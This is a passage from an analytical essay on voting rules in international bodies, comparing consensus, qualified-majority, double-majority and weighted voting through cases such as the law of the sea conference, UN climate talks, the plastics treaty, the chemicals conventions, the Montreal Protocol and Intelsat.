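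The best rule has the lowest sum of external costs and decision costs. Considering only external costs would always favour unanimity, and Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge in another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, that considering only decision costs would favour dictatorship.

They draw curves and give no figures, but an invented example shows how the sum changes. Suppose a body has ten members and *k* of them must agree. Let the external cost be *s*(10 − *k*), where *s* is how much is at stake, and let the decision cost be *k*².

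| Members who must agree (*k*) | Decision cost | External cost, low stakes (*s* = 12) | Total | External cost, high stakes (*s* = 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 72 | 88 | 120 | 136 |
| 6 | 36 | 48 | **84** | 80 | 116 |
| 8 | 64 | 24 | 88 | 40 | 104 |
| 9 | 81 | 12 | 93 | 20 | 101 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | **100** |

The best rule requires six members to agree when the stakes are low and all ten when they are high. Raising the requirement from nine members to ten adds 19 to the decision cost and saves *s*, so unanimity is worth having only if *s* is more than 19.

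The example also shows why a state might refuse to join a body that votes. Suppose the stakes are high and having no body would cost a member 110. If seven members must agree, the total cost is 109, so joining is just worthwhile. If only six must agree, the total is 116, and the member would rather stay out.

Buchanan and Tullock were wary of unanimity in large groups, because each voter then has "a monopoly of an essential resource", their own consent, and can demand most of the gains in return for it. They thought the cost of bargaining in a sizeable group might approach infinity. If such hold-outs add 30 to the decision cost at *k* = 10, the high-stakes total rises to 130 and the best rule becomes nine out of ten, which is close to the International Renewable Energy Agency's version of consensus.

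They nevertheless favoured near unanimity for decisions that could take away established rights, such as property rights. *The Rule of Unanimity* gives the example of oil producers who share one pool. An owner with more modern equipment than most others may want limits on drilling but has reason to fear quotas set by a majority. A state with a modern fishing fleet is in much the same position.

The model assumes that people choose the rule without knowing whether they will usually be in the majority, but states often do know. Buchanan and Tullock warn that their analysis has little relevance where lasting, predictable coalitions exist, and such coalitions are common in international bodies. A state that fishes for krill, for example, knows which side it will be on when the Antarctic commission discusses krill. Members may then have no single best rule to agree on, since those who expect to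 lose votes will prefer consensus and those who expect to win will not.

Rae (1975) raises a more basic objection, that a universal right of consent is logically unattainable. If one state blocks a limit on fishing, the others have to live with a catch they never agreed to. Buchanan and Tullock accept part of this, saying that people could be sure of never bearing costs imposed by others only if private actions also needed everyone's approval. Consensus in an international body therefore protects a state from the body's decisions but not from what the other members do when the body decides nothing.

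### Which bodies choose unanimity

If the model is roughly right, unanimity should be more common in bodies where the stakes are high and less common in large ones, where agreement is harder to reach. Blake and Payton's data fit both predictions. They looked for the original voting rules of 334 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, and found them for 266. According to Forethought, about 45 percent of these chose majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted voting.

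Blake and Payton estimate that smaller bodies were much more likely to choose unanimity. The probability was about 50 percent for an otherwise typical body with five founding members, about 25 percent with 15, and close to zero with more than 40. Dealing with international security raised the probability by 48 percentage points, and dealing with economic matters (excluding banks and commodity organisations) raised it by 36. Banks and funds, which depend on a few large contributors, were 76 points more likely to have weighted voting. How democratic the founders were made no significant difference.

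These figures show what governments wanted when they founded a body, not how well the rule later worked. They cover only the rule for ordinary business in each organisation's highest organ. Blake and Payton also count consensus as unanimity, which Gould criticises. When she coded the two separately, unanimity was the rarest rule, and more than 40 percent of organisations used consensus by 2012. However, Forethought cites a survey in which people who worked at international organisations thought that consensus rules made those organisations worse at solving problems.

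### How the law of the sea conference negotiated

The case for consensus is stronger if negotiators can make agreement easier to reach. The best-known attempt to do so was the UN conference of 1973–82 that wrote the Convention on the Law of the Sea. *Negotiating by Consensus* (Buzan, 1981) describes it as a major international experiment. The conference was a hard test because governments had failed to agree on the width of territorial seas at conferences in 1958 and 1960, and this one began without a draft treaty.

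The delegates first had to agree on how to decide. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, wanted simple majorities. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and European Economic Community members wanted a more inclusive rule. The compromise, known as the gentleman's agreement, committed the conference to making every effort to reach consensus and to not voting on matters of substance until it had exhausted those efforts. The UN's *Conference Diplomacy* (2014) explains that the conference could vote on such a matter only after deciding that further efforts were useless. That decision required two-thirds of those voting and a majority of all the states taking part in the session.

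The delegates also treated the treaty as a *package deal*. A state might accept a navigation rule it disliked in return for a fishing rule it wanted, for example, but only if it could be sure the others would not later drop the fishing rule. The Convention therefore allows reservations only where it expressly permits them.

The next problem was the number of competing proposals. In 1975 the conference asked the chair of each of its three main committees to write a *single negotiating text*, with one draft article on each issue instead of a list of alternatives. The chairs could choose among the proposals or write their own. Buzan explains that such a text has no official status and commits nobody, but it draws states away from their opening positions and gives them one document to argue about.

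This gave the chairs great power, since delegations found it hard to change a text once it existed. In 1977 the conference's officers merged the drafts into one document, and seven smaller groups took on the hardest remaining issues. From then on, the officers would revise the document only if a change had "widespread and substantial support". A state that disliked an article now had to persuade others to change it, whereas earlier it could have kept its own alternative under discussion.

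Near the end of the conference, the president used delay to discourage votes. When states submitted amendments in April 1982, the president postponed voting on them for eight days to look for agreement, according to the UN's official records. One proposal would have prevented amendments adopted by the later review conference from taking effect until every party had ratified them, the UN record of another meeting shows. The president warned that a divisive amendment could break the conference's consensus and asked sponsors not to insist on votes. Several agreed, and Spain gave up some of its amendments, according to the UN record of that appeal. The conference then decided that it had exhausted its efforts to reach agreement, and held its final vote.

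The method had drawbacks besides the nine years it took. Buzan warns that delegates may agree on words because the words are vague. An example is the phrase "peaceful purposes", which an earlier UN declaration on the seabed left undefined. Buzan also reports that Edward Miles, who also studied the conference, thought nobody should try anything like it again.

On the first day 117 states signed the Convention, and by November 2014 it had 166 parties, including the European Union. But many industrial states stayed out until the 1994 Agreement met their main objections. This is fairly good evidence that states are slower to join a regime when others have outvoted them or ignored their objections. However, if the conference had required consensus to the end, there would have been no treaty to sign in 1982.

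### Majorities that bargain anyway

The main objection is that a minority can win concessions even when no single state can block, because a majority able to vote may still choose to bargain. The law of the sea conference supports this. According to Lockwood Payton's *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (2010), the Group of 77 had 103 members at the 1974 session, well over two-thirds of the states present. If they had stayed united, they could have declared efforts at consensus exhausted and started voting. They kept negotiating because a treaty without the main maritime powers would have been worth much less to them.

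Many other bodies can vote but seldom do. The South Centre's *Analytical Note on Implementation of Consensus in MC14 Preparations* (2026) quotes the WTO's founding agreement, which requires members to "continue the practice of decision-making by consensus". On most matters members can vote if they cannot reach consensus, but they almost never have. Van den Bossche mentions the vote on admitting Ecuador as one of the rare exceptions. The UN General Assembly adopts about three-quarters of its resolutions without a vote, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank rarely hold formal votes either.

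Van den Bossche replies that WTO members avoid voting because they value consensus, so the rarity of votes counts in favour of consensus. That may be true of the WTO, but it does not show that members need the power to block. A better reply is that the possibility of a vote affects the bargain even if nobody calls one. Lockwood Payton quotes a description of the vote as "a threat, an inducement to achieve consensus". Blake and Payton report that loan proposals at the Inter-American Development Bank have been withdrawn because they would have lost a formal vote. By the same logic, a minority that is sure to lose a vote can expect only what the majority is willing to give it.

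Defenders can add that majorities bargain mainly with states they need. The United States could threaten to stay out of the Convention, but few governments would have changed a draft to keep a small landlocked country in. A formal right to block should be worth more to a state like that.

Lockwood Payton doubts that small states gain much from consensus in practice. She argues that states push for consensus when they expect to be outvoted, as the rich powers did after decolonisation. Of the 18 organisations in her data whose charters provide for both consensus and voting, 78 percent had a major power among their founders, compared with 59 percent of those that provide only for voting, though the difference is not statistically significant. She also argues that consensus makes it easier for powerful states to buy support with aid or loans, because no public vote reveals who changed sides.

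Her own account of the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that led to the WTO, is more encouraging for weaker states. A group of developing countries and middle powers withheld consensus on starting the round, and the United States, the European Community and Japan agreed to include issues the group wanted. But the industrial countries would probably have lost a vote, so the group's potential allies may have mattered as much as its right to object.

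India's block on the investment agreement is a clearer test, because the WTO's rules do not allow a vote on adding it. If they did, the 129 supporters would have had much less reason to wait for India's list of safeguards.

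## The case for voting when consensus fails

India's block at the WTO got one member's concerns heard but delayed 129 others. Reformers think the delay usually outweighs the benefit. Most would still seek consensus first, but let members vote if it fails. The required majority would be low enough that a handful of states could not stop a decision, but high enough that a large minority could.

Supporters of voting argue that under consensus, states that profit from the freedom to pollute or fish can keep it by rejecting every proposed text, so they have little reason to bargain. David Azoulay, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, says in Dialogue Earth's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* that the threat of a vote gives them a reason, because nobody wants to end up on the losing side.

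### Underdal's law and its limits

The political scientist Arild Underdal stated the complaint about consensus as a general rule, the "law of the least ambitious program", in a 1980 book on fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. When a measure needs the agreement of all significant parties, and they judge it "only on its own merits", without reference to other issues, Underdal wrote that "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". The law assumes that states foresee the results of their choices and care only about their own gains and losses.

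Suppose nine states are negotiating a uniform cut in emissions. The first would accept at most 5 percent, the second 10 percent, and so on up to 45 percent for the ninth. Under consensus the cut cannot exceed 5 percent, although eight of the nine would go further. If six votes are enough, the cut can reach 20 percent, because six states would accept that much.

Underdal knew that arguments, pressure and *side payments* (compensation for agreeing) can move a reluctant state. In the example, though, the others would have to win over three states to reach 20 percent, and each could demand a lot in return. Underdal's law also doesn't apply to negotiations that use *issue linkage*, the trading of concessions across issues, as in the package deal at the law of the sea conference. Underdal later narrowed the law to states whose participation is indispensable, since an agreement can go ahead without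 the rest.

Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), give two examples from the European Community of the 1980s. In talks on pollution from large power plants, where agreement required unanimity, Britain was the least willing member. It gave in after the other governments compensated its allies and left it isolated. Talks on catalytic converters for small cars also stalled under unanimity, but the reluctant group was large enough to keep resisting. Agreement on a strict standard became possible after the Community switched to majority voting.

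Hovi and Sprinz also point out that the law assumes there is no common rule yet, so that without agreement each state does as it likes. Where a rule already exists, unanimity protects it. In 1996–97 a British-led group of governments tried to curb the European Court of Justice but failed because treaty changes needed every member state's consent. A qualified majority requirement can have a similar effect. The convention on trade in endangered species requires two-thirds of the votes either to ban trade in a species or to lift a ban, so just over a third can keep a ban in place.

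Even the order of proposals can affect the outcome. In one of their models, two states each prefer either of two reforms to no reform. The state that prefers the second proposal blocks the first, knowing that the other state will then accept the second. The more ambitious reform therefore passes if it is proposed second. Underdal's law is best read as a claim about new restrictions that impose uncompensated costs on states whose participation the agreement needs. Many environmental negotiations involve such restrictions.

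### Climate: consensus by gavel

The UN climate convention of 1992 has nearly 200 parties and no working rule for voting on substantive matters. According to Mother Jones' *One rule is dooming the UN climate talks* (2025), Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and their allies objected in 1991 to a clause that would have allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. The clause became draft rule 42 of the rules of procedure. The parties have never adopted it, and their annual conferences (COPs) apply only the rest of the draft rules.

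This leaves the president of each conference to judge whether an objection prevents consensus. In Copenhagen in 2009, a small group of states, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, objected to the main agreement, and the conference only "took note" of it. A year later in Cancún, Bolivia alone objected to a package that established the Green Climate Fund, arguing that the promised emission cuts were too weak. The president, Patricia Espinosa of Mexico, replied that consensus did not give one state a veto, and declared the package adopted. Bolivia threatened to go to the International Court of Justice, but the decisions stood and the fund went ahead.

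At the 2012 UN climate conference in Doha, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus objected to limits on the use of spare emission allowances from the first round of Kyoto Protocol targets. The conference's Qatari president, Abdullah bin Hamad al-Attiyah, gavelled through the package containing the second round of targets while Russia was trying to get the floor. The following June, the three states refused to adopt the agenda of one of the main negotiating bodies without a discussion of decision-making procedures, and that body did no substantive work for the whole two-week session. The Doha targets also needed ratification by three-quarters of the Protocol's parties, and took effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

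These episodes support an argument for voting that reformers seldom make. Without a vote, the strength of a country's veto in the climate talks depends on which country it is and who is in the chair. Bolivia lost outright, while Russia lost but could retaliate against the others. Superinteressante's *Por que a COP31 terminou sem acordo?* (2026) likewise concludes that objections usually succeed when they have political weight. A two-thirds vote would at least count Bolivia and Russia equally.

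Presidents have continued to gavel decisions through. Down To Earth's *Are UN climate summits a waste of time?* reports that at COP30 in Brazil in November 2025, the European Union and some African and Latin American countries protested that the presidency had rushed decisions without letting them intervene.

COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without its main political decision, the "Antalya Pact". Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the central dispute was whether to reaffirm a 2023 commitment to move away from fossil fuels. Oil producers had opposed such language, and the final draft did not mention fossil fuels. This time the states that wanted a stronger text rejected it. They included the European Union, Panama, Norway and several small island states, according to Exame's *União Europeia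 diz não, e COP31 fica sem acordo político* (2026). The Arab Group, the African Group, China and India accepted it.

Each camp had therefore blocked the other's version. Separate talks on cutting emissions also ended without a decision. Saudi Arabia and Russia had objected to the draft, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). Hindustan Times' *COP31 ends without a deal* reports that some other decisions passed, including one on the Green Climate Fund.

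A vote might not have helped the reformers in Antalya. If 196 states had voted under a two-thirds rule, 66 could have blocked the pact. Exame's list of refusals comes to at least 38. The United Kingdom, Japan and the group of least developed countries said there was no consensus. Their votes might have brought the opposition above 66, but some might have abstained. A text that left out fossil fuels could well have passed. The reformers' best answer is that the presidency would have written a different text if it had not needed Saudi Arabia's consent. That is plausible, but nobody knows whether two-thirds of the parties would have voted for stronger language.

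The failure renewed calls for change. Panama demanded a path to simple-majority voting in an open letter during the conference, according to National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, called the consensus requirement the "root problem" and said that changing it requires consensus. Changing the rules of procedure does require consensus, but the parties can amend the convention itself by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails. In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed an amendment to allow voting, but the parties never adopted it. Such an amendment would bind only the states that ratified it, so the parties could disagree about which decisions were valid.

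Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, has defended consensus by pointing to the 2015 Paris Agreement, which he said helped lower projected warming by 2100 from almost 5°C to 2.6°C. His argument has weight because Paris brought in nearly every large emitter, but it did so by letting each country set its own target, the kind of agreement Underdal's law predicts. Mother Jones cites an assessment by the research project Climate Action Tracker that no country's pledge is in line with the agreement's 1.5°C goal. After Antalya, Stiell also acknowledged that the system had fallen short and called for a review with outside advice on possible reforms.

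### Plastics: the voting rule in dispute

Governments agreed in March 2022 to negotiate a treaty on plastic pollution. Rule 38.1 of the draft rules for the talks allowed a two-thirds vote on matters of substance if consensus failed. At the 2023 session in Paris, Saudi Arabia challenged the rule, with support from Iran, India, Brazil and China, and the argument took up about two of the five days.

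The dispute ended in a statement that members had different views on rule 38.1 and would "recall this lack of agreement" if anyone invoked it before they had adopted the rules. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 31 May 2023* (2023) records that India accepted this wording on the understanding that nobody would apply the rule. The objection was to voting on the content of the treaty. The same delegates filled four seats on the committee's bureau by secret ballot that week, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 May* (2023).

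Two sessions, each meant to finish the treaty, then failed, in Busan in late 2024 and in Geneva in August 2025. The main disputes were over limits on plastic production, controls on harmful chemicals, and money. In Geneva the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso, issued a draft without production limits or chemical controls, and states in favor of both rejected it. He issued a revised text just before 1 am on the last night. Nigeria complained that including production caps crossed a red line, and the Arab Group refused to accept the text as a basis for further talks, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025).

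Delegates drew opposite lessons. Colombia blamed a small number of states "who simply do not want an agreement", and Fiji criticised an overreliance on consensus. Viet Nam insisted that every decision be made by consensus. India wanted consensus for later amendments to the treaty and its annexes as well, which would let a single state keep a harmful product off a future list.

Vayas resigned in October 2025. When 156 countries met in Geneva the following February to replace him, Kuwait, Iran and Russia asked for more time to find a candidate everyone could accept. After hours without progress, the countries voted, and Julio Cordano of Chile won in the second round (Millard, 2026, *Chile's climate summit chief to lead plastic pollution treaty talks*). The vote was on a person and did not revive rule 38.1, so some campaigners seem to have been premature in declaring that the talks had escaped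 the "consensus trap".

Cordano thinks a deal is possible at the next session, in Nairobi in March 2027, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Cordano has circulated a paper of possible treaty articles, which heads of delegation are due to discuss in December 2026. The paper includes optional wording that would exclude the production of primary plastics, or only the amount produced, from the treaty. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports that about 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of production. The United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any limit.

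The hundred countries that support production limits might not be enough to adopt a treaty by vote. If all 183 states at the 2025 Geneva session voted, a two-thirds majority would be 122. The supporters could reach two-thirds on their own only if at least 33 other states abstained or stayed away. But they would have far more than the 62 votes needed to block a treaty that dealt only with waste. A voting rule would probably not give them the treaty they want at once, but it would force their opponents to look for allies, which a state does not need when it can block alone under consensus.

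### Chemicals: two treaties with different rules

Two chemicals treaties come closest to a controlled comparison, because most states belong to both and their parties have met jointly since 2013. The Rotterdam Convention, with 167 parties, regulates trade. Listing a chemical under it means exporters need the importing country's informed consent, but does not ban the chemical. The Stockholm Convention, with 186 parties, restricts or eliminates *persistent organic pollutants*, toxic substances that stay in the environment for a long time. Under both treaties, an expert committee recommends chemicals and the parties decide whether to list them. Rotterdam's parties can list a chemical only by consensus, while Stockholm's can list one by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails.

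The results of three recent meetings suggest that a Rotterdam listing is harder to get, even though it demands much less. The table draws on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) and Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos as countries resist transparency* (2025).

| Meeting | Rotterdam: listed | Rotterdam: not agreed | Stockholm: listed | Stockholm: not agreed |
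|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Rotterdam's parties approved 5 of 24 proposals, and Stockholm's approved all 7. The Rotterdam figure includes some chemicals more than once because the same proposals come up repeatedly.

One of these is chrysotile, or white asbestos, a cancer-causing fibre that builders in many countries still use. Rotterdam's expert committee recommended listing it, and the parties agree that it meets all the criteria. In June 2011 Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam objected, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Canada, then an exporter, dropped its opposition in 2012, but under consensus any remaining objector can still block a listing, and Russia, which had meanwhile joined the convention, opposed this one along with others. A handful of countries blocked it again in 2017, according to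 Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*. Chrysotile was still unlisted after the 2025 meeting.

Chrysotile is not a persistent organic pollutant, so Stockholm's parties could not have listed it. Chlorpyrifos, a pesticide that can harm the development of children's brains, allows a more direct comparison because the parties to both treaties considered it at the same joint meeting in 2025. Stockholm's parties agreed to eliminate it, with 22 temporary exemptions. Days later, Rotterdam's parties could not agree even to require an importer's consent. Russia and India, a major producer and exporter of the pesticide, were prominent among the opponents.

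The Stockholm decision on chlorpyrifos was by consensus, so the option to vote can have mattered only as a threat. That threat may also have mattered for long-chain PFCAs, a group of industrial chemicals used to repel water and grease. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that Russia opposed listing them and wanted more research. The parties compromised by listing them at the same meeting with exemptions. Russia's objection would have been enough to stop a listing under the Rotterdam Convention.

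In 2015, the parties to the Stockholm Convention voted 94 to 2, with 8 abstentions, to list pentachlorophenol, a pesticide and wood preservative, over India's opposition. The listing did not bind India, because it had declared on joining that new listings would apply to it only if it ratified them. Other parties can opt out of a new listing within a year.

Exemptions and opt-outs complicate the comparison, since India may have accepted the chlorpyrifos decision because of these options and not because it feared a vote. The treaties also cover different chemicals, and many of Rotterdam's disputed pesticides are still in wide use, whereas industry has already abandoned some of Stockholm's pollutants. Exporters may fear that a Rotterdam listing will be treated as a ban, and Rotterdam has no time-limited exemptions to soften the effect. Still, the gap between the treaties is large, and the chlorpyrifos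 case involved the same chemical at the same time under both. Voting, exemptions and opt-outs together seem to explain much of the gap, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

Parties to the Rotterdam Convention sometimes reach consensus after years of disagreement. In 2025 they listed certain formulations of the pesticide fenthion after a decade of blocks. Down To Earth mentions two possible reasons: countries had technical help with alternatives, and, according to speculation, nobody was making or using the product any more. If the second is right, the parties agreed to control the trade only after it had almost ended.

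In 2023, frustrated parties proposed a new annex for the blocked chemicals that would have applied only to countries that ratified it. Adding an annex required amending the convention, and an amendment, unlike a listing, can pass by a three-quarters vote. The proposal fell just short, so more than a handful of states must have voted against it, although some may have objected more to having two classes of listing than to controls on the chemicals.

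### The compromise in the high seas treaty

The high seas treaty of 2023, in force since January 2026, allows states both to vote when consensus fails and to opt out of the result. Under its procedure for marine protected areas, set out in the opening section, the parties must first seek consensus. If they fail, they can adopt a measure by a three-quarters vote, but only after a two-thirds majority finds that efforts to reach consensus are exhausted. The required finding prevents a majority from going straight to a vote, and the three-quarters threshold means that a measure needs support well beyond the states that first proposed it.

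An outvoted state that opts out on one of the listed grounds must explain its reasons in writing. It must also adopt, as far as practicable, alternative measures with an equivalent effect, and it must report on those measures to the other parties. It must generally avoid acts that would undermine the protected area.

Under this arrangement, one state cannot stop the others, as it can under consensus, and a majority cannot impose a measure on a state that has a recognised legal or practical objection. Its weakness is that the objecting state is the first to judge whether its grounds are good and its alternatives equivalent. The treaty must also respect the powers of existing bodies, so it gives no simple way round a block in the Antarctic fisheries commission. Its parties have not yet adopted a protected area, so the arrangement is still untested.

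### Will producers ignore a rule they voted against?

Defenders of consensus reply that outvoted states may ignore the result. If those states are the main producers, the majority may have replaced a weak but effective agreement with a strong one that doesn't work.

How much this matters depends on the outvoted states' share of emissions, *s*. In the example of the nine states, consensus would give a cut of 5 percent and a vote would give 20 percent. If the outvoted states make no cuts at all, the vote lowers total emissions by 20 × (1 − *s*) percent, which is more than 5 percent as long as *s* is below three-quarters. Production may also move to the states that ignore the rule. If that cancels half of what the others achieve, the vote is better only if *s* is below one-half. A vote against a few minor producers is therefore worth holding even if they all defy it, but a vote against states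 with most of the production may be worse than a modest consensus. The ozone treaty guards against this by requiring separate majorities of developed and developing countries.

When consensus produces no agreement, as in the plastics talks in 2024 and 2025, a rule that only some states follow just has to be better than no rule. It would still fail if production moved to states that don't follow it. This is a real danger for plastics, since the United States and Saudi Arabia could expand as others cut back. Supporters of a production cap would need a way to restrict imports from countries outside it.

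The objection is weakest for chemicals listings. A Rotterdam listing mainly helps importing countries, which can refuse a shipment whether or not the producing country voted for the listing. Importers would lose something if an exporter opted out and stopped seeking their consent, but when a listing is blocked under the current consensus rule, they get no protection from it, even from exporters that would have complied. In 2011, five objectors could deny that protection to more than a hundred other parties, most of which had no chrysotile industry to defend.

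The climate cases support the objection more strongly. Russia could not undo the Doha decision, but it could stop other work for two weeks, and a larger group of outvoted states could disrupt more. A vote on a political text such as the Antalya Pact would not have obliged Saudi Arabia to produce less oil either, but it would have shown how many governments wanted the transition and let them say so in the conference's name.

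## The case for giving the block to those with most at stake

Consensus lets any state stop a rule, however little the rule would affect it. A two-thirds majority, by contrast, can overrule the largest producer of a chemical, whose vote counts the same as that of a state that has never made any. Some treaties instead give blocking power to the states that would bear most of the burden or that control the resource. They require a separate majority in each of two or more groups, give some members more votes, or reserve seats, as the UN Charter does for the Security Council's permanent members.

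If a rule can't work without certain producer states, they can already defeat it when outvoted, by staying out or ignoring it. A formal block gives them a reason to join. Other states lose the block they would have under consensus, so a country with little at stake can no longer demand concessions in return for its consent. One objection is that the states with most at stake are often the ones causing the harm. Supporters can answer that a body may require several of them to act together to block a decision, so that no single polluter can hold up the rest. That depends on the threshold, which the ozone treaty, the satellite body Intelsat and the International Monetary Fund set very differently.

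### The ozone treaty's double majority

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, and halons, used to fight fires. Its parties can tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers through a procedure called an *adjustment*. The amended text, in *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), sets out the steps:

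1. The parties start from expert assessments of the science, the available technology and the costs.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. At the meeting, the parties make every effort to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, they can vote as a last resort. The proposal needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting.
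5. Six months after formal notice of the decision, unless the decision sets another date, it binds every party, including those that voted against it.

No national parliament has to ratify an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, points out that this procedure avoids both of the usual ways of changing environmental treaties, which are to let states opt out of a new rule or to wait for each state to ratify it. By joining, states in effect consent to adjustments in advance, but only to changes of a limited kind. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

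Adjustments could take effect much faster than amendments. By November 2004, 175 of the Protocol's 188 parties had ratified the 1990 amendment, 164 the 1992 amendment, 121 the 1997 amendment and 84 the 1999 amendment (Gehring 2007, *Treaty-Making and Treaty Evolution*). The latest amendment bound fewer than half of the parties after five years, whereas a change to the CFC schedule could bind them all in a little over six months. Every party eventually ratified all four amendments, so the advantage of the adjustment procedure was speed.

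### From consumption to group majorities

Under the 1987 voting rule, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those in favour had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. The parties replaced the consumption test with the two group majorities at their London meeting, in a text the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published as *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990).

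Suppose 60 parties vote, 25 developed countries and 35 developing, and two of the developed countries use 55 percent of the chemicals. Under the 1987 rule, those two could block an adjustment that the other 58 wanted. Under the 1990 rule, they would need 11 more developed countries to join them, because it takes 13 of the 25 to prevent a majority in that group. Eighteen of the 35 developing countries could also block the adjustment, as could any 21 parties regardless of group.

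The amendment therefore took the block away from the heaviest individual users and gave it to the developed countries as a group. Developing countries, which had counted for little under the old test because they used little of the chemicals, gained a block of their own. That block mattered more in 1990 than it does now, because developing countries now hold more than two-thirds of the votes. A third of all parties can block a decision under the ordinary two-thirds rule, and that is a smaller number than half of the developing countries, so the ordinary rule already protects them. Today the double majority mainly protects the developed countries.

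Another clause of the 1987 treaty also took consumption into account, and it made a restriction hard to undo. Under the original wording, given in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), a 50 percent cut in CFCs would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, with at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Parties with just over a third of consumption could therefore keep the cut in place.

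### What the parties did with the rule

The first schedule required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. The parties adjusted this to a 75 percent cut from 1994 and a complete phase-out from 1996, except for uses they agreed were essential and some production for developing countries. For halons, the original treaty only froze consumption at its 1986 level. An adjustment in 1990 set a phase-out by 2000, and the parties later brought the date forward to January 1994. The parties adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. At the 2007 meeting, they sped up the phase-out of HCFCs, which industry had introduced to replace CFCs.

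The parties to the Montreal Protocol hardly ever needed to vote. They "didn't vote on anything until 2016", according to the magazine Grist, so the first six rounds of tightening all passed by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have helped them agree, as it may have under the Stockholm Convention, but this can't be confirmed from the ozone record alone, because nobody knows which states would have held out if votes had not been allowed.

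The double majority probably made governments more willing to accept binding adjustments. A government might well hesitate to let a two-thirds majority of all states rewrite its industrial regulations, but it has less to fear if most countries in a similar economic position must agree first.

### What else helped in the ozone case

The voting rule does not explain the whole result. DeSombre called the ozone treaty "remarkably particular", and several of its advantages had nothing to do with votes.

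One was that companies could replace the chemicals, though this was less clear in 1987 than it looks now. The American manufacturer DuPont had stopped looking for most CFC substitutes in the early 1980s and started again only in 1986, during the treaty negotiations. An industry association said that year that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future. But in 1988 companies announced competitively priced substitutes for uses in electronics and food packaging. Many other substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, and developing them made sense only because the treaty guaranteed that customers would have to switch. American taxes also helped, roughly tripling the price of many ozone-depleting chemicals by the mid-1990s.

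The CFC industry was also fairly concentrated, and some of its main producers were the companies best placed to sell the replacements. American manufacturers expected strict rules at home in any case and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones. The firms with most to lose from a ban could therefore also gain from a worldwide one, unlike most oil companies in the climate talks.

In 1990 the parties set up a fund of between $160 million and $240 million for three years to pay developing countries' extra costs of compliance. Gehring credits the wider bargain, which included this fund, with bringing in important developing countries. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could delay the controls by ten years. If the promised money or technology fell short, a developing country could give notice that it was unable to comply, and the other parties could not start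 non-compliance proceedings against it until they had considered the matter. This was a considerable safeguard for a state that could be outvoted. Gallagher saw the 1990 revision as the pattern for later environmental bargains between rich and poor countries.

Trade rules penalized countries that stayed out. Parties had to ban imports of the original group of controlled chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. Under the UNEP text, a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical also counts as a non-party for that chemical, unless a meeting of the parties finds that it complies fully anyway. A country could refuse to ratify an amendment, but it risked losing suppliers and customers.

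These advantages would have helped under almost any voting rule. The double majority seems to be a good rule for a treaty that already has them, but the ozone case offers little evidence of how the rule would work without them.

### Intelsat: votes in proportion to use

Weighted voting gives the block to individual members according to their size. Intelsat is a useful example because its founders worked out the weights to a fraction of a percent. The United States and its allies set it up in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites, and an American company, COMSAT, managed it. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes a similar structure for an AI project, the United States had the technology to build a satellite system alone but wanted partners largely for prestige in its rivalry with the Soviet Union.

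Each member had a quota based on its expected use. The quota fixed its share of the costs, its share of ownership and its number of votes. The founding treaty, in HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists these quotas:

| Member | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
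| Other European members | 9.9 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |

The governing committee was supposed to act unanimously. If it couldn't, it decided ordinary matters by a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could win alone. The other members' main protection on those matters was the quorum, because the committee could not meet if members with more than 30.5 votes stayed away.

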